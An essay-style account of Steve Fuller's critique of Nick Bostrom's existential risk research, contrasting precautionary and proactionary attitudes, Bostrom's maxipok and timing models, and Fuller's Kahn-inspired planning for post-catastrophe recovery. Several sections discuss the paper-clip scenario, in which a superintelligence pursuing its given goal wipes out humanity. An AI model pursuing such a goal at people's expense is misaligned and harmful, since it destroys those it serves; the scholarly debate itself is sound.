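# Steve Fuller's critique of existential risk research

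## Fuller, Bostrom and two attitudes to risk

Steve Fuller is an American sociologist and philosopher at the University of Warwick in England. He defends transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. In two short essays from September 2015 and March 2016, he criticised existential risk research, the academic field that studies dangers capable of ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, did more than anyone to establish that field and is himself a prominent transhumanist. Fuller objects that Bostrom treats risk as a threat, when a transhumanist ought to treat it as an opportunity. Fuller had developed the theory behind this objection over several years in a newspaper column, interviews and a book.

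Fuller trained in the history and philosophy of science and received his doctorate from the University of Pittsburgh in 1985. He has been a professor at Warwick since 1999 and holds its Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology. According to the University of Warwick's *Professor Steve Fuller appointed to Auguste Comte Chair in Social Epistemology*, social epistemology uses the humanities and social sciences to address philosophical and policy questions about how people produce knowledge. Fuller founded the field's first journal in 1987 and published its first book a year later. He brings the same interest to his writing on risk, where he tends to treat a new technology as an experiment on society and to ask who may run it and who gets to learn from the result.

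Between 2011 and 2014, Fuller published three books under the heading "Humanity 2.0", his name for a change in how people understand what a human being is. In the last, *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Veronika Lipińska (2014) offered a favourable attitude to risk as the foundation of transhumanism. In a review, Scalambrino (2014) picks out the book's religious notion of "theomimesis", the idea that human intellect is close enough to God's for people to take over creation and perhaps improve it. Fuller was already controversial. In 2005 he testified in an American court for a school district that required the teaching of intelligent design, and many scientists and philosophers attacked him for it.

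### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, which sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

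The word "permanently" distinguishes existential risks from other disasters. A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, falls outside the definition because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom says explicitly that this does not make such events acceptable.

The 2002 paper has four groups of existential disaster, with the names bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced them with four classes built around "technological maturity", meaning roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that a civilisation could achieve:

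- **Human extinction.** Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation.** Humanity survives but never gets there, for example because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- **Flawed realisation.** Humanity gets there in a way that is bad beyond repair. A badly programmed superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) might impose the wrong goals for good.
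- **Subsequent ruination.** Humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for ever.

Of Bostrom's classes of existential risk, only extinction requires that everyone die. Permanent stagnation matters most to the disagreement with Fuller, because under it a lasting halt to technological progress counts as a catastrophe in its own right. One of Bostrom's 2002 examples is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance to stop further development.

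Bostrom derives from this a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He argues that the future could contain vastly more people than the present, so even a small change in the chance of losing it outweighs most other things a benefactor could do. Maxipok differs from the older rule "maximin", which is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. No option removes every chance of extinction, so all options have much the same worst case, and maximin gives little guidance about preventing it. Under maxipok one compares probabilities, so a dangerous technology can be the better choice if it lowers the total risk.

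In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent. He expected the largest dangers to come from advanced technology, such as engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and machine intelligence. People learned to handle fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to try again.

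In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to work on such questions. According to the *FHI Final Report*, the institute was originally planned to run for three years, and its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and other disciplines. It lasted nearly nineteen years, and its researchers wrote on pandemics, nanotechnology, human enhancement and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Cambridge also gained a similar body, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, the year before Fuller's first essay. Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as growing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy.

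### Precaution and its rival

Fuller places Bostrom on the side of the precautionary principle, the rule that an innovation which might do grave harm should be restricted even while the harm is uncertain. The principle has no single agreed text, and its versions differ widely. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". The Wingspread Declaration of January 1998 goes much further, since it applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, has no clause about cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

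The philosopher Max More wrote the main counter-principle after a 2004 online summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he argues that because people's freedom to innovate is valuable, even critical, to humanity, those who want to restrict an innovation must justify the restriction. He gives seven rules for judging their case, and the revised version (2005) has ten. Decision makers should count the benefits lost through a restriction as fully as the harms it prevents, treat natural and technological dangers alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe, keep the restriction proportionate, and set a date to review it.

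More's proactionary principle is less radical than its slogans. He allows for restrictions and expects some of them to pass. The principle is close to a cost-benefit procedure with a presumption in favour of the innovator. His complaint that the precautionary principle always assumes the worst case fits the Wingspread version much better than the Rio one, though he rejects every version.

A hypothetical medical case shows how the two principles differ. A new gene therapy treats a disease that affects thousands of people and kills 100 of them a year. Early trials suggest it would save 60 of those 100. Nobody knows its effects after the first year, and a longer trial would delay approval by three years.

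A regulator who follows the Wingspread wording orders the longer trial because the developer cannot yet show that the therapy is safe. The 180 patients who die during the delay (60 a year for three years) do not enter the calculation. More's regulator starts with those deaths and weighs them against the therapy's risk. Suppose specialists see a one-in-ten chance that the therapy will eventually kill 500 of the people who take it. The expected toll is 0.1 × 500, or 50 deaths, so the regulator approves the therapy, probably with compulsory monitoring. A regulator who follows the Rio wording might well do the same, because it is hard to call a delay cost-effective when it is likely to cause more deaths than it prevents.

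If the same therapy used an engineered virus with a one-in-a-million chance of escaping and killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, not counting future generations. Maxipok would count against approval unless the therapy lowered other existential risks by more. More's rules conflict here. One in a million is hardly a significant probability, and he ranks immediate threats above distant ones, but he also gives priority to irreversible harms, and extinction is irreversible. He proposed his principle in response to disputes over pesticides, modified crops and medical biotechnology, where people would survive a mistake and could correct it. It includes no rule for weighing a tiny chance of extinction.

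### What Fuller adds

Fuller adopts More's proactionary principle by name, but he treats it as a temperament rather than a procedure for judging restrictions. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, a Breakthrough Institute interview, he sums it up as the claim that people do better to embrace risk as an opportunity than to fear it as a threat. He describes precaution as the doctor's oath to do no harm, extended to the whole environment, and says the proactionary motto is closer to "No pain, no gain". He says the difference between the two camps is whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about our competence in managing risk.

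Fuller also connects risk with human nature. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, he writes that proactionaries see calculated risk-taking as essential to progress, and the capacity for progress as what defines the species. On this view, a society that avoids risk gives up part of what makes it human, as well as some useful inventions. Fuller (2015) makes a related point in *A Response to Michael Crow*, a letter about the future of a university school. He says that the human future, meaning what counts as flourishing rather than sheer survival, will depend on whether people treat risk by default as a threat or as an opportunity.

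This gives a reason to go ahead with the gene therapy that More's regulator did not use. Fuller holds that laboratory work, simulations and even clinical trials provide only a map of what might happen, and that some knowledge comes only from intervening in the real world. On this view, the therapy's unknown side effects are part of what society would learn by using it. Fuller keeps precaution as a "side constraint", which anyone who wants to apply it must argue for case by case. He puts great weight on compensation because he accepts that people will get hurt. He says proactionaries think about how to make good damage that precautionaries see as an irreversible loss. *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* (Fuller 2018) later took this further with "precipitatory governance", in which policy assumes that some harm will occur and plans in advance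 to benefit from it.

Fuller's other addition is political: he wants an active state, whereas More's principle protects innovators from regulators and could be read as plain libertarianism. In *The Future of Ideological Conflict* (2012), Fuller suggests that a proactionary state would operate like a venture capitalist on a grand scale and encourage its citizens to go beyond current norms. He thinks the welfare state was once somewhat like this. In his account, the American and British reformers who built it meant to improve people's powers, and its defenders only later came to describe it as a safety net. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), he complains that both friends and enemies of the welfare state now see it mainly as a protection against threats.

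Fuller expects the two attitudes to risk to replace the left-right divide. He argues that each side already contains two groups that do not belong together: communitarians and technocrats on the left, and traditionalists and libertarians on the right. He predicts that communitarians and traditionalists will form a precautionary pole that respects natural limits, while technocrats and libertarians will form a proactionary one. He calls this a 90-degree turn of the political axis, with the precautionary pole "down" and the proactionary pole "up". In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, he credits the up-down divide to the Iranian futurist FM-2030, who held that if the earth runs short of room or resources, people should find more in space.

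Little evidence supported this forecast at the time. Fuller conceded in 2012 that both principles were marginal in mainstream politics. Two years later, when the interviewer asked him where the realignment was visible, he pointed to a magazine article about the Pope's environmentalism and to the Breakthrough Institute itself, where he was a senior research fellow. The scheme is more useful for understanding how Fuller interprets other people, including Bostrom.

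### A dispute within transhumanism

Bostrom is an awkward fit for the precautionary pole. He and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to get the public thinking about human enhancement technologies, according to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*. In 2004 he and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that promotes the use of technology for freedom and human flourishing. The institute took over the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had published the 2002 paper on existential risk. Bostrom had once edited the journal, according to its *Journal History*. Fuller was an affiliate scholar at the institute, and both of his essays against existential risk research appeared on its website.

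In his 2016 essay for the IEET, Fuller calls Bostrom a founder of contemporary transhumanism and grants that Bostrom does not want to stop research on artificial intelligence. In his 2015 IEET essay, he had called the concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". This charge of inconsistency has force only if wanting a radically different future commits a person to a relaxed view of the dangers on the way. Fuller assumes that it does when he places people on his up-down axis. Bostrom, however, defines existential risk so that permanently failing to reach a posthuman future counts as a disaster, and he therefore wants people to be careful about how they try to reach it.

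## The charge that existential risk research is too precautionary

Fuller's 2015 essay responds to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted its opening under the title *Why Superintelligence May Not Help Us Think about Existential Risks – or Transhumanism*. Throughout, Fuller has in mind a machine that can rewrite its own program, improves itself very fast, and pursues whatever objective its makers gave it, however silly. In the best-known version, the objective is to collect paper clips, and the machine ends up devoting the whole planet to the task. The machine is a danger to people because they are in its way, not because it hates them or rebels against them.

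In the 2016 essay, Fuller extends his criticism from this scenario to the idea of existential risk in general. Some of his complaints are much stronger than others when checked against what Bostrom wrote.

### Threat and opportunity

In the 2015 IEET essay, Fuller complains that Bostrom concentrates on preventing the worst consequences of a superintelligence and neglects the opportunities it might create. He suspects that this focus comes from the paper-clip example, in which everyone dies and nobody is left to make use of the change.

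The charge misdescribes Bostrom, who counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket is stable on the launch pad and in space, but in between it burns fuel that will soon run out. Throttling back to hover would keep it up a little longer, and then it would crash. The better policy is to burn fuel faster and escape the earth's gravity.

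Bostrom does ask for care about the order in which technologies arrive, because some capabilities might ruin any civilisation that acquired them before it had the insight and coordination to handle them. In his 2002 paper, he called the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them "differential technological development". Other critics find this approach too enthusiastic about technology. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, call Bostrom's definitions techno-utopian.

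Fuller's complaint is stronger when it concerns speed. A temporary halt is not an existential catastrophe, and in 2013 Bostrom wrote that even a delay of several million years is "brief" when the aim is to put humanity on the right track. On this view, a posthuman future is something to protect, but hardly ever a reason to move sooner. Bostrom's priorities do look precautionary to a transhumanist who wants people now alive to live longer, because those people would not benefit from a future that arrives in a million years.

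In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of living people. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would let medicine hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch still lengthens the average life as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

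The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets the launch wait for safety research, the answer becomes more cautious. Each year of waiting lowers the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. In the simplest version of the model, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If a year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold comes to about 19 per cent. A world that starts at 20 per cent should then wait about eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent a little over nine years. More elaborate versions often favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before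 full deployment, because researchers can learn a great deal about safety once they have the real system to test. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts forgone benefits in years of life, much as More's principle requires. But the paper appeared a decade after Fuller's essays, does not cite him, and leaves out future generations. In the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had planned a second analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk but set it aside. He told a reader in the comments that he would not argue that the standpoint he used is the correct one. In a footnote to the paper, he also mentions his 2003 argument that very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. So Bostrom can give serious weight to what is lost through delay, but only by leaving the usual framework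 of existential risk.

Fuller's 2016 IEET essay makes a separate point about how this work affects other people. He describes a "growing trade" in the management of existential risks, and says the worry behind it has led some observers to wonder whether a halt might be better after all. In his view, this has given the precautionary principle new life as a general outlook. Later events partly support him. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, called for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom is now among those who argue against them, and his 2026 paper lists many ways a pause could backfire, for instance by driving the work into military programmes or by hardening into a permanent ban.

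Fuller's word "trade" suggests that the researchers have a stake in the alarm, but he does not develop the point. In 2015 he had remarked only that institutes for the subject now existed on both sides of the Atlantic. He does not explain how FHI chose its topics or who paid for them, and he seems not to have written a longer analysis of the institute.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a doubter should believe in God anyway, because not believing could lead to eternal damnation. Fuller thinks the idea of existential risk has a similar psychological effect, because the outcome is so terrible that people take it seriously even though it is very unlikely.

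In his 2013 paper, Bostrom supposes that the earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, the expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or a hundred million lives.

Bostrom then repeats the exercise with minds that run on computers throughout the accessible universe, for which he gives a lower bound of 10⁵² lives. Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he says, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually multiply to 10³⁰, so he understates his own case by a factor of ten billion, and it is hard to feel that numbers like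 these should guide anyone.

However, the tiny number in these sums is the amount by which somebody's effort lowers the risk, and estimates of the risk itself are much larger. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. An informal poll of mainly academic experts gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. He warns that such estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement and that the people polled may not be representative. But anyone who accepts the 19 per cent can justify concern without counting future generations, since 0.19 × 8 billion is about 1.5 billion expected deaths among people alive today. A patient with a one-in-five chance of dying is not making Pascal's wager by seeking treatment. The comparison with Pascal's wager fits Yudkowsky and Soares even less.

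The charge does fit the use of Bostrom's figures to rank good causes. If the figures are right, a donor should choose a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction over saving a million people for certain. Bostrom wrote the best-known story about this difficulty, in which a mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it seems worth the price. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger uses research on existential risk instead. Bostrom also admits, in a note to his 2013 paper, that extremely small chances raise important unresolved problems for this kind of ethics.

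A critic who thinks the danger is remote would do better to dispute the probabilities directly. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also a transhumanist, did so in the same year as Fuller's first essay. Goertzel (2015) says that Bostrom's formal arguments in *Superintelligence* show that the worst cases are possible, but that the book's informal discussion often treats them as likely. Fuller gives no estimate of his own, and bases his view that extinction is so improbable on a general claim about human abilities.

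### Human weakness and human strength

In the 2016 essay, Fuller says that existential risk researchers underestimate both the weakness and the strength of human intelligence. In his view, people are too weak to make a weapon that could annihilate humanity, but strong enough to recover from any errors they make in the normal advance of science and technology.

Fuller offers no evidence for the claim about weakness. For the claim about recovery, he gives some historical examples. The most concrete, from his 2018 article on precipitatory governance, are West Germany and Japan, which lost the Second World War and by the 1960s were setting social and economic trends for the world. He adds the condition that the record of human knowledge must survive the catastrophe more or less intact. He calls this "not a trivial assumption", though he thinks digital archives make it more plausible. The examples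 are weak support for a claim about the whole species. Both countries rebuilt with American help in a world that still had working factories, banks and universities, and no such outside world would remain after a global catastrophe.

Bostrom partly agrees with Fuller about recovery. In 2013 he wrote that one might expect people to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a complete collapse, perhaps following a nuclear war. In his view, anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain why recovery would fail. The possible reasons he gives include the loss of some critical resource, or a discovery that lets tiny groups repeatedly bring down civilisation.

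The main disagreement is about whether people could cause extinction at all, and Fuller's position on this is hard to defend. The superintelligence in Bostrom's scenario is more capable than the people who built it, rather than a weapon they control, so we can infer little about what it could do from the limits of human intelligence. It is also unsafe to infer from past experience that destructive technologies will always stay manageable. Bostrom considers it fortunate that nuclear bombs need fissile material that is rare and expensive to make, but the next such discovery might need only cheap ingredients.

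Fuller's other writing is also in tension with this charge. In the 2018 article he endorses the idea that the abilities to create and to destroy are fundamentally similar. If people can hope to take over creation and improve on it, as he and Lipińska proposed in *The Proactionary Imperative*, then their power to destroy it ought to grow at the same rate.

A confident sceptic has to allow for being mistaken. Bostrom points out that when scientists conclude that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance of a flaw in their analysis may be much larger than their estimate of the chance of the disaster. Suppose that Fuller is 95 per cent sure that humans cannot cause their own extinction, and that the risk is 20 per cent if he is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

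### Cyborgs and the "cishuman"

Fuller's most distinctive objection is that Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and machines. "Where are the cyborgs in this doomsday scenario?" he asks in the 2015 IEET essay. He thinks the scenario belongs with Karel Čapek's 1920 play *Rossum's Universal Robots*, and that later science fiction made progress by blending people with computers. He also cites Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of the fear that technology has escaped human control. Fuller says people at that time worried more about becoming like machines than about being dominated by them. He thinks a transhumanist might welcome a merger of humans and machines.

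Fuller's objection rests on his view that humans are only "contingently" located in the body of *Homo sapiens*. Linnaeus named the species for the character of its mind, and Fuller asks whether such a mind might be better off in something other than an upright ape.

Fuller later coined the word "cishuman", modelled on "cisgender", for the view, which he rejects, that only those born *Homo sapiens* count as human. *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist* uses the term in criticising the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, who accepts gene technology and implanted chips but doubts that anyone could live on in digital form, so his enhanced people always remain biological. Fuller thinks this misses what More, Ray Kurzweil and others wanted when they revived transhumanism in the 1990s, which was to move humanity from carbon to silicon. He also mentions the artist Neil Harbisson, who has an antenna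 in his skull that turns light into sound and who campaigns for cyborg rights as distinct from human rights.

The label does not suit Bostrom, though it may suit Sorgner. Fuller claims that Bostrom "refuses to consider" a humanity outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. Two years before Fuller's essay, Bostrom had defined "humanity" as intelligent life that originates on earth, and said he saw no reason to think that the boundaries of the biological species match what we value. He wrote that people changing themselves until they no longer belonged to the species need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, and that permanently preventing such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. The minds in his estimate of 10⁵² lives are emulations, or working copies of human brains on computers. *Superintelligence* discusses emulation and brain-computer interfaces as possible routes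 to greater intelligence, though Bostrom doubts that implants are a promising one.

Bostrom insists that a successor should have qualities worth caring about. One of his examples of a flawed future is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth. If humanity can leave its body behind, Fuller also needs a test for whether a given machine carries it on. A "sapient" mind is not enough, because the paper-clip machine would have one. He also gives no reason to expect people to merge with machines before someone builds a superintelligence that has no use for humans.

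### Adaptive preferences

Fuller ends the 2015 essay by arguing that the main danger is instead adaptive preference formation, a term from social psychology for coming to want what one expects to get. He says people find security in wanting the world they think most likely. Throughout the history of technology, he argues, they have often reorganised their lives around an innovation and judged its benefits greater than its drawbacks, although nobody could really calculate either.

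Fuller's account of the primary existential risk sounds like a warning that people will talk themselves into accepting a bad future. But he also uses the process he describes there to measure success, which he says depends largely on whether people, perhaps in the following generation, have changed their values enough to see the result as positive overall. He concedes that those who did not survive the transition, or who formed their values before it, might judge it differently.

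Fuller has kept to this view. In a recent online conversation with the journalist Andrew Revkin and the science writer John Horgan, he said that people get "very hyped up about future generations". Revkin's *Meet "Death of Science" author John Horgan and Steve Fuller* quotes him as saying that later generations will take their idea of a good life from whatever they are born into, and will no more think like us than we think like Aristotle. He was talking about science and technology in general, not about Bostrom or FHI.

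An earlier exchange helps explain why the concession about non-survivors does not trouble Fuller more. In *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (Griffith and Fuller 2014), he says that the winners may be other people with whom we identify, now or in the future, and that our humanity lies largely in this ability to identify with other generations. On this view, someone can lose badly in a transition and still regard it as a success. That may be true of a person who chooses the sacrifice, but it is much less convincing when applied to people who never agreed to it, and Fuller's test gives their judgement no weight once they are dead.

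This is a serious point against Bostrom, who wants to protect what "we have reason to value" across changes that may last for millions of years. Aristotle defended slavery, and few people now regret that his values did not prevail. Bostrom answers in the 2013 paper that we may be deeply confused about what is good and should therefore preserve our ability to find out. He imagines a genie that grants humanity any future it wishes for, and says that we might all agree on a wish and still be terribly mistaken. He wants humanity to gain knowledge and power without corrupting its values, and to improve them if possible.

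Unlike Fuller's test, this lets Bostrom treat adaptive preferences as a danger. In a note on how a regime might permanently block progress, Bostrom mentions "neurochemical manipulation" as one means of keeping it in power. If such a regime drugged its subjects into contentment, their children might well see the change as positive overall, in which case it would pass Fuller's test. The test cannot be applied to extinction, which leaves no later generation to judge it.

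## Fuller's alternative: preparing for life after a catastrophe

Fuller wants planners to start from a disaster that kills much of humanity but not all of it. He thinks this is much more likely than extinction, and that the worst climate scenarios are of this kind. In his 2015 IEET essay, he suggests imagining that some disasters "have already come to pass" and redesigning the world so that people can carry on regardless. In his 2016 IEET essay, he proposes that social scientists describe a disaster to people and ask which essential parts of human life it would take away. Policymakers would then support inventions that recover those things in a new form, or strengthen them, before the disaster happens. Society would keep the inventions even if the disaster never came.

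Suppose a country depends on rice from a river delta, and salt water would kill the rice. A planner who follows Fuller assumes that the sea has already flooded the fields. The country needs food, but not necessarily from these fields, so the government pays now for crops that tolerate salt. If the sea stays back, farmers can plant the new crops on salty land that was useless before. A warehouse of emergency rations would also protect the country, but it would be a pure loss if the flood never came. Fuller's claim that "we win even – and especially – if Doomsday never happens" therefore holds only for preparations whose everyday uses cover their cost.

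### Thinking the unthinkable

Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* two years later. Fuller describes Kahn's scenario as a nuclear war in which, say, 25 to 50 per cent of the world's population dies over a fairly short period, and the survivors have to rebuild. In Fuller's account, Kahn argued that people should develop in advance the technologies for the day after Doomsday, which was also likely to be easier politically than trying to prevent Doomsday by, for example, unilateral nuclear disarmament.

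By the late 1950s many people assumed that a nuclear war would finish mankind, a belief much like the one Fuller objects to in Bostrom. Kahn replied, in a line quoted by the Hoover Institution, that "disasters come in very different sizes". *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) collects passages in which Kahn separates a war with two million deaths from one with a hundred million. Kahn also points out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years. But Fuller's range is much higher, at 750 million to 1.5 billion people, whereas a hundred million was only about 3 per cent of the world's population in 1960.

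Planning for the aftermath of a nuclear war was fairly mundane work. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) covers shelters, long-term fallout and economic recovery. In *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958), Kahn proposed that the government start with a programme costing around $500 million.

Kahn wanted to prevent war as well as prepare to recover from it. In a 1960 magazine extract, he describes the ability to fight and survive a war as insurance against an unintentional one, and as a way to make American threats credible and so help deter Soviet aggression. He also says that the world is very unlikely to live with an uncontrolled arms race for several decades, and that the two sides will need at least implicit agreements about weapons. Fuller contrasts Kahn's position with unilateral disarmament, which Kahn did reject,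 but leaves out the other kinds of prevention Kahn wanted.

Fuller also claims that American policymakers largely followed Kahn's advice. On recovery, however, the American report *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* says that the country has no realistic plans for managing whatever resources survive, and that its national emergency plan, issued in 1964, is out of date. The government did spend heavily on military technology, and Fuller is right that Silicon Valley benefited. But most of that technology was for deterring or fighting a war, and rebuilding after one was a minor concern.

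The 2015 essay makes the stranger claim that Kahn's picture of a nuclear future provided grounds in the 1960s for promoting racially mixed marriages and disability-friendly environments. The supposed link is that radiation would cause more mutations, which would make people more tolerant of biological diversity. Fuller cites no passage from Kahn for this. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) lists genetic problems among the risks of war that might affect a decision to fight. The US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967 because they denied people equal protection of the law, a reason unrelated to radiation.

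### The internet and other gains from war

Fuller argues more broadly that war forces people to decide what they can do without and what they must preserve. He says that historians have long noticed bursts of invention in wartime, and that industry later adapts the results for civilian use. He compares this to a vaccine, which turns a threat into a benefit. But he counts the inventions that war produced and ignores those that it delayed or prevented. He is usually alert to this sort of omission, since he insists that a ban on genetically modified crops results in lost science.

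His main example is the internet, which he says the United States developed as a distributed network in case a nuclear attack took down the more centralised telephone system. This fairly describes an unbuilt network that Paul Baran designed at RAND, not the internet.

Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, looked for a way to let several hundred stations communicate after an enemy attack. An attacker can disable a network that depends on a few central exchanges by destroying only those. Baran proposed a grid in which each station would pass on short blocks of digital data by whatever route was still open. He simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations and counted the survivors that could still reach the largest connected group. With about three times the minimum number of links, the grid could lose half its stations and almost all the others could still communicate. The links could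 also be cheap and unreliable, because links that were down half the time did little harm when all the stations were working.

According to the Charles Babbage Institute's *Paul Baran Interview* (1990), Baran decided in 1966 against implementing the network. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the internet's direct ancestor, the ARPANET. Baran told Wired it was a myth that the ARPANET was meant to withstand nuclear strikes, and the Internet Society's *A Brief History of the Internet* (1997) calls the story a "false rumor". Robert Taylor, an ARPA official, had several terminals, each connected to a different computer, and wanted a single terminal that could reach any of them. In *ARPAnet and nuclear survivability*, Press (2009) quotes the internet pioneer Vint Cerf as saying that Larry Roberts, the ARPANET's manager, confirmed that its purpose was to share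 resources.

Some evidence supports the other side. In *When the words Internet was design to survive a nuclear war*, Crocker (2019) says that Steve Lukasik, who directed ARPA for several of the critical years, gave nuclear survivability as one of his reasons for funding the ARPANET. The Internet Society also accepts that later work on connecting separate networks emphasised the ability to survive large losses.

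Fuller could still argue that fear of nuclear war produced packet switching, the technique of sending data in small blocks that can take different routes. Baran agrees that its origin is "very much Cold War", but it would probably have been invented anyway, because Donald Davies came up with the same idea independently at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a civilian institution. Baran's purpose also weakens Fuller's case, since Baran meant his network to help prevent nuclear war. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* explains, he reasoned that leaders who knew they could always hit back would be less likely to rush into one.

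### The advantage of backwardness

Fuller thinks the survivors of a catastrophe might even have an advantage over the people who came before it. He takes this idea from the Harvard economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who argued that each country can industrialise faster than its predecessors by learning from them without following every step. In the 2018 article, Fuller adds that a latecomer is not burdened by a particular past, such as England's long route to industry through the enclosure of land. People rebuilding after a catastrophe could learn from the old civilisation in the same way, as long as its records survived.

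But countries that industrialised late could buy machines, borrow money and hire engineers from the leaders. Like West Germany and Japan, they had outside help, so they are no better a guide. Cold War studies of recovery were moderately hopeful. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but found no historical reason for pessimism about ultimate recovery. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a later American study, even a few million survivors could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, though they would be disproportionately rural and lack some key industrial skills. These findings support Fuller's belief that people could recover, but do not suggest that they would be better placed than before.

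### Reliable and maintainable design

Fuller finds the words "resilience" and "adaptability" unclear, so he starts from a distinction between reliable and maintainable tools that the archaeologist Peter Bleed drew in a 1986 article on hunting weapons. A reliable tool is "overdesigned" to take every stress that its maker anticipates, although most of them never occur. A maintainable tool is "underdesigned" and may well break, but its user can easily replace the broken part. A hunter might carry one heavy spear that almost never snaps, or a light one with a detachable point and a bag of spare points.

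In 2016 Fuller preferred maintainable systems because he assumed that disasters are unpredictable. A society that has prepared thoroughly for the likely dangers may be unable to cope with a very unlikely one. Yet in 2015 he had praised "overdesign", by which he meant preparing for the worst and benefiting even if it does not happen. He used the Cold War to illustrate both positions and did not mention the change.

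The two essays are partly compatible. In the 2015 essay, Fuller likes overdesign because the spare capacity proves useful in peacetime, whereas in the 2016 essay he worries about relying on a list of foreseen dangers. A system can have spare capacity and still be easy to repair. Baran's grid had many more links than it needed, used cheap parts and routed messages around damage.

But Baran chose the number of links to suit the attack he expected, and he found that such a network deteriorates rapidly once an attack passes a certain strength. His design therefore prepares for a foreseen danger, which Fuller considered inadequate in 2016. Fuller's later preference for maintainable systems also has a limit, because such systems need someone to maintain them. If a failure would kill everyone, a system is useful only if it does not fail.

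### Precipitatory governance

In his 2018 article, Fuller turns this approach into a general policy principle, precipitatory governance. The European Union and many scholars use "responsible innovation" to mean trying to foresee the harm a technology might do and to let the people it may affect shape its development. Fuller wants responsibility to continue after a technology has done harm, which for him includes getting the most good out of that harm.

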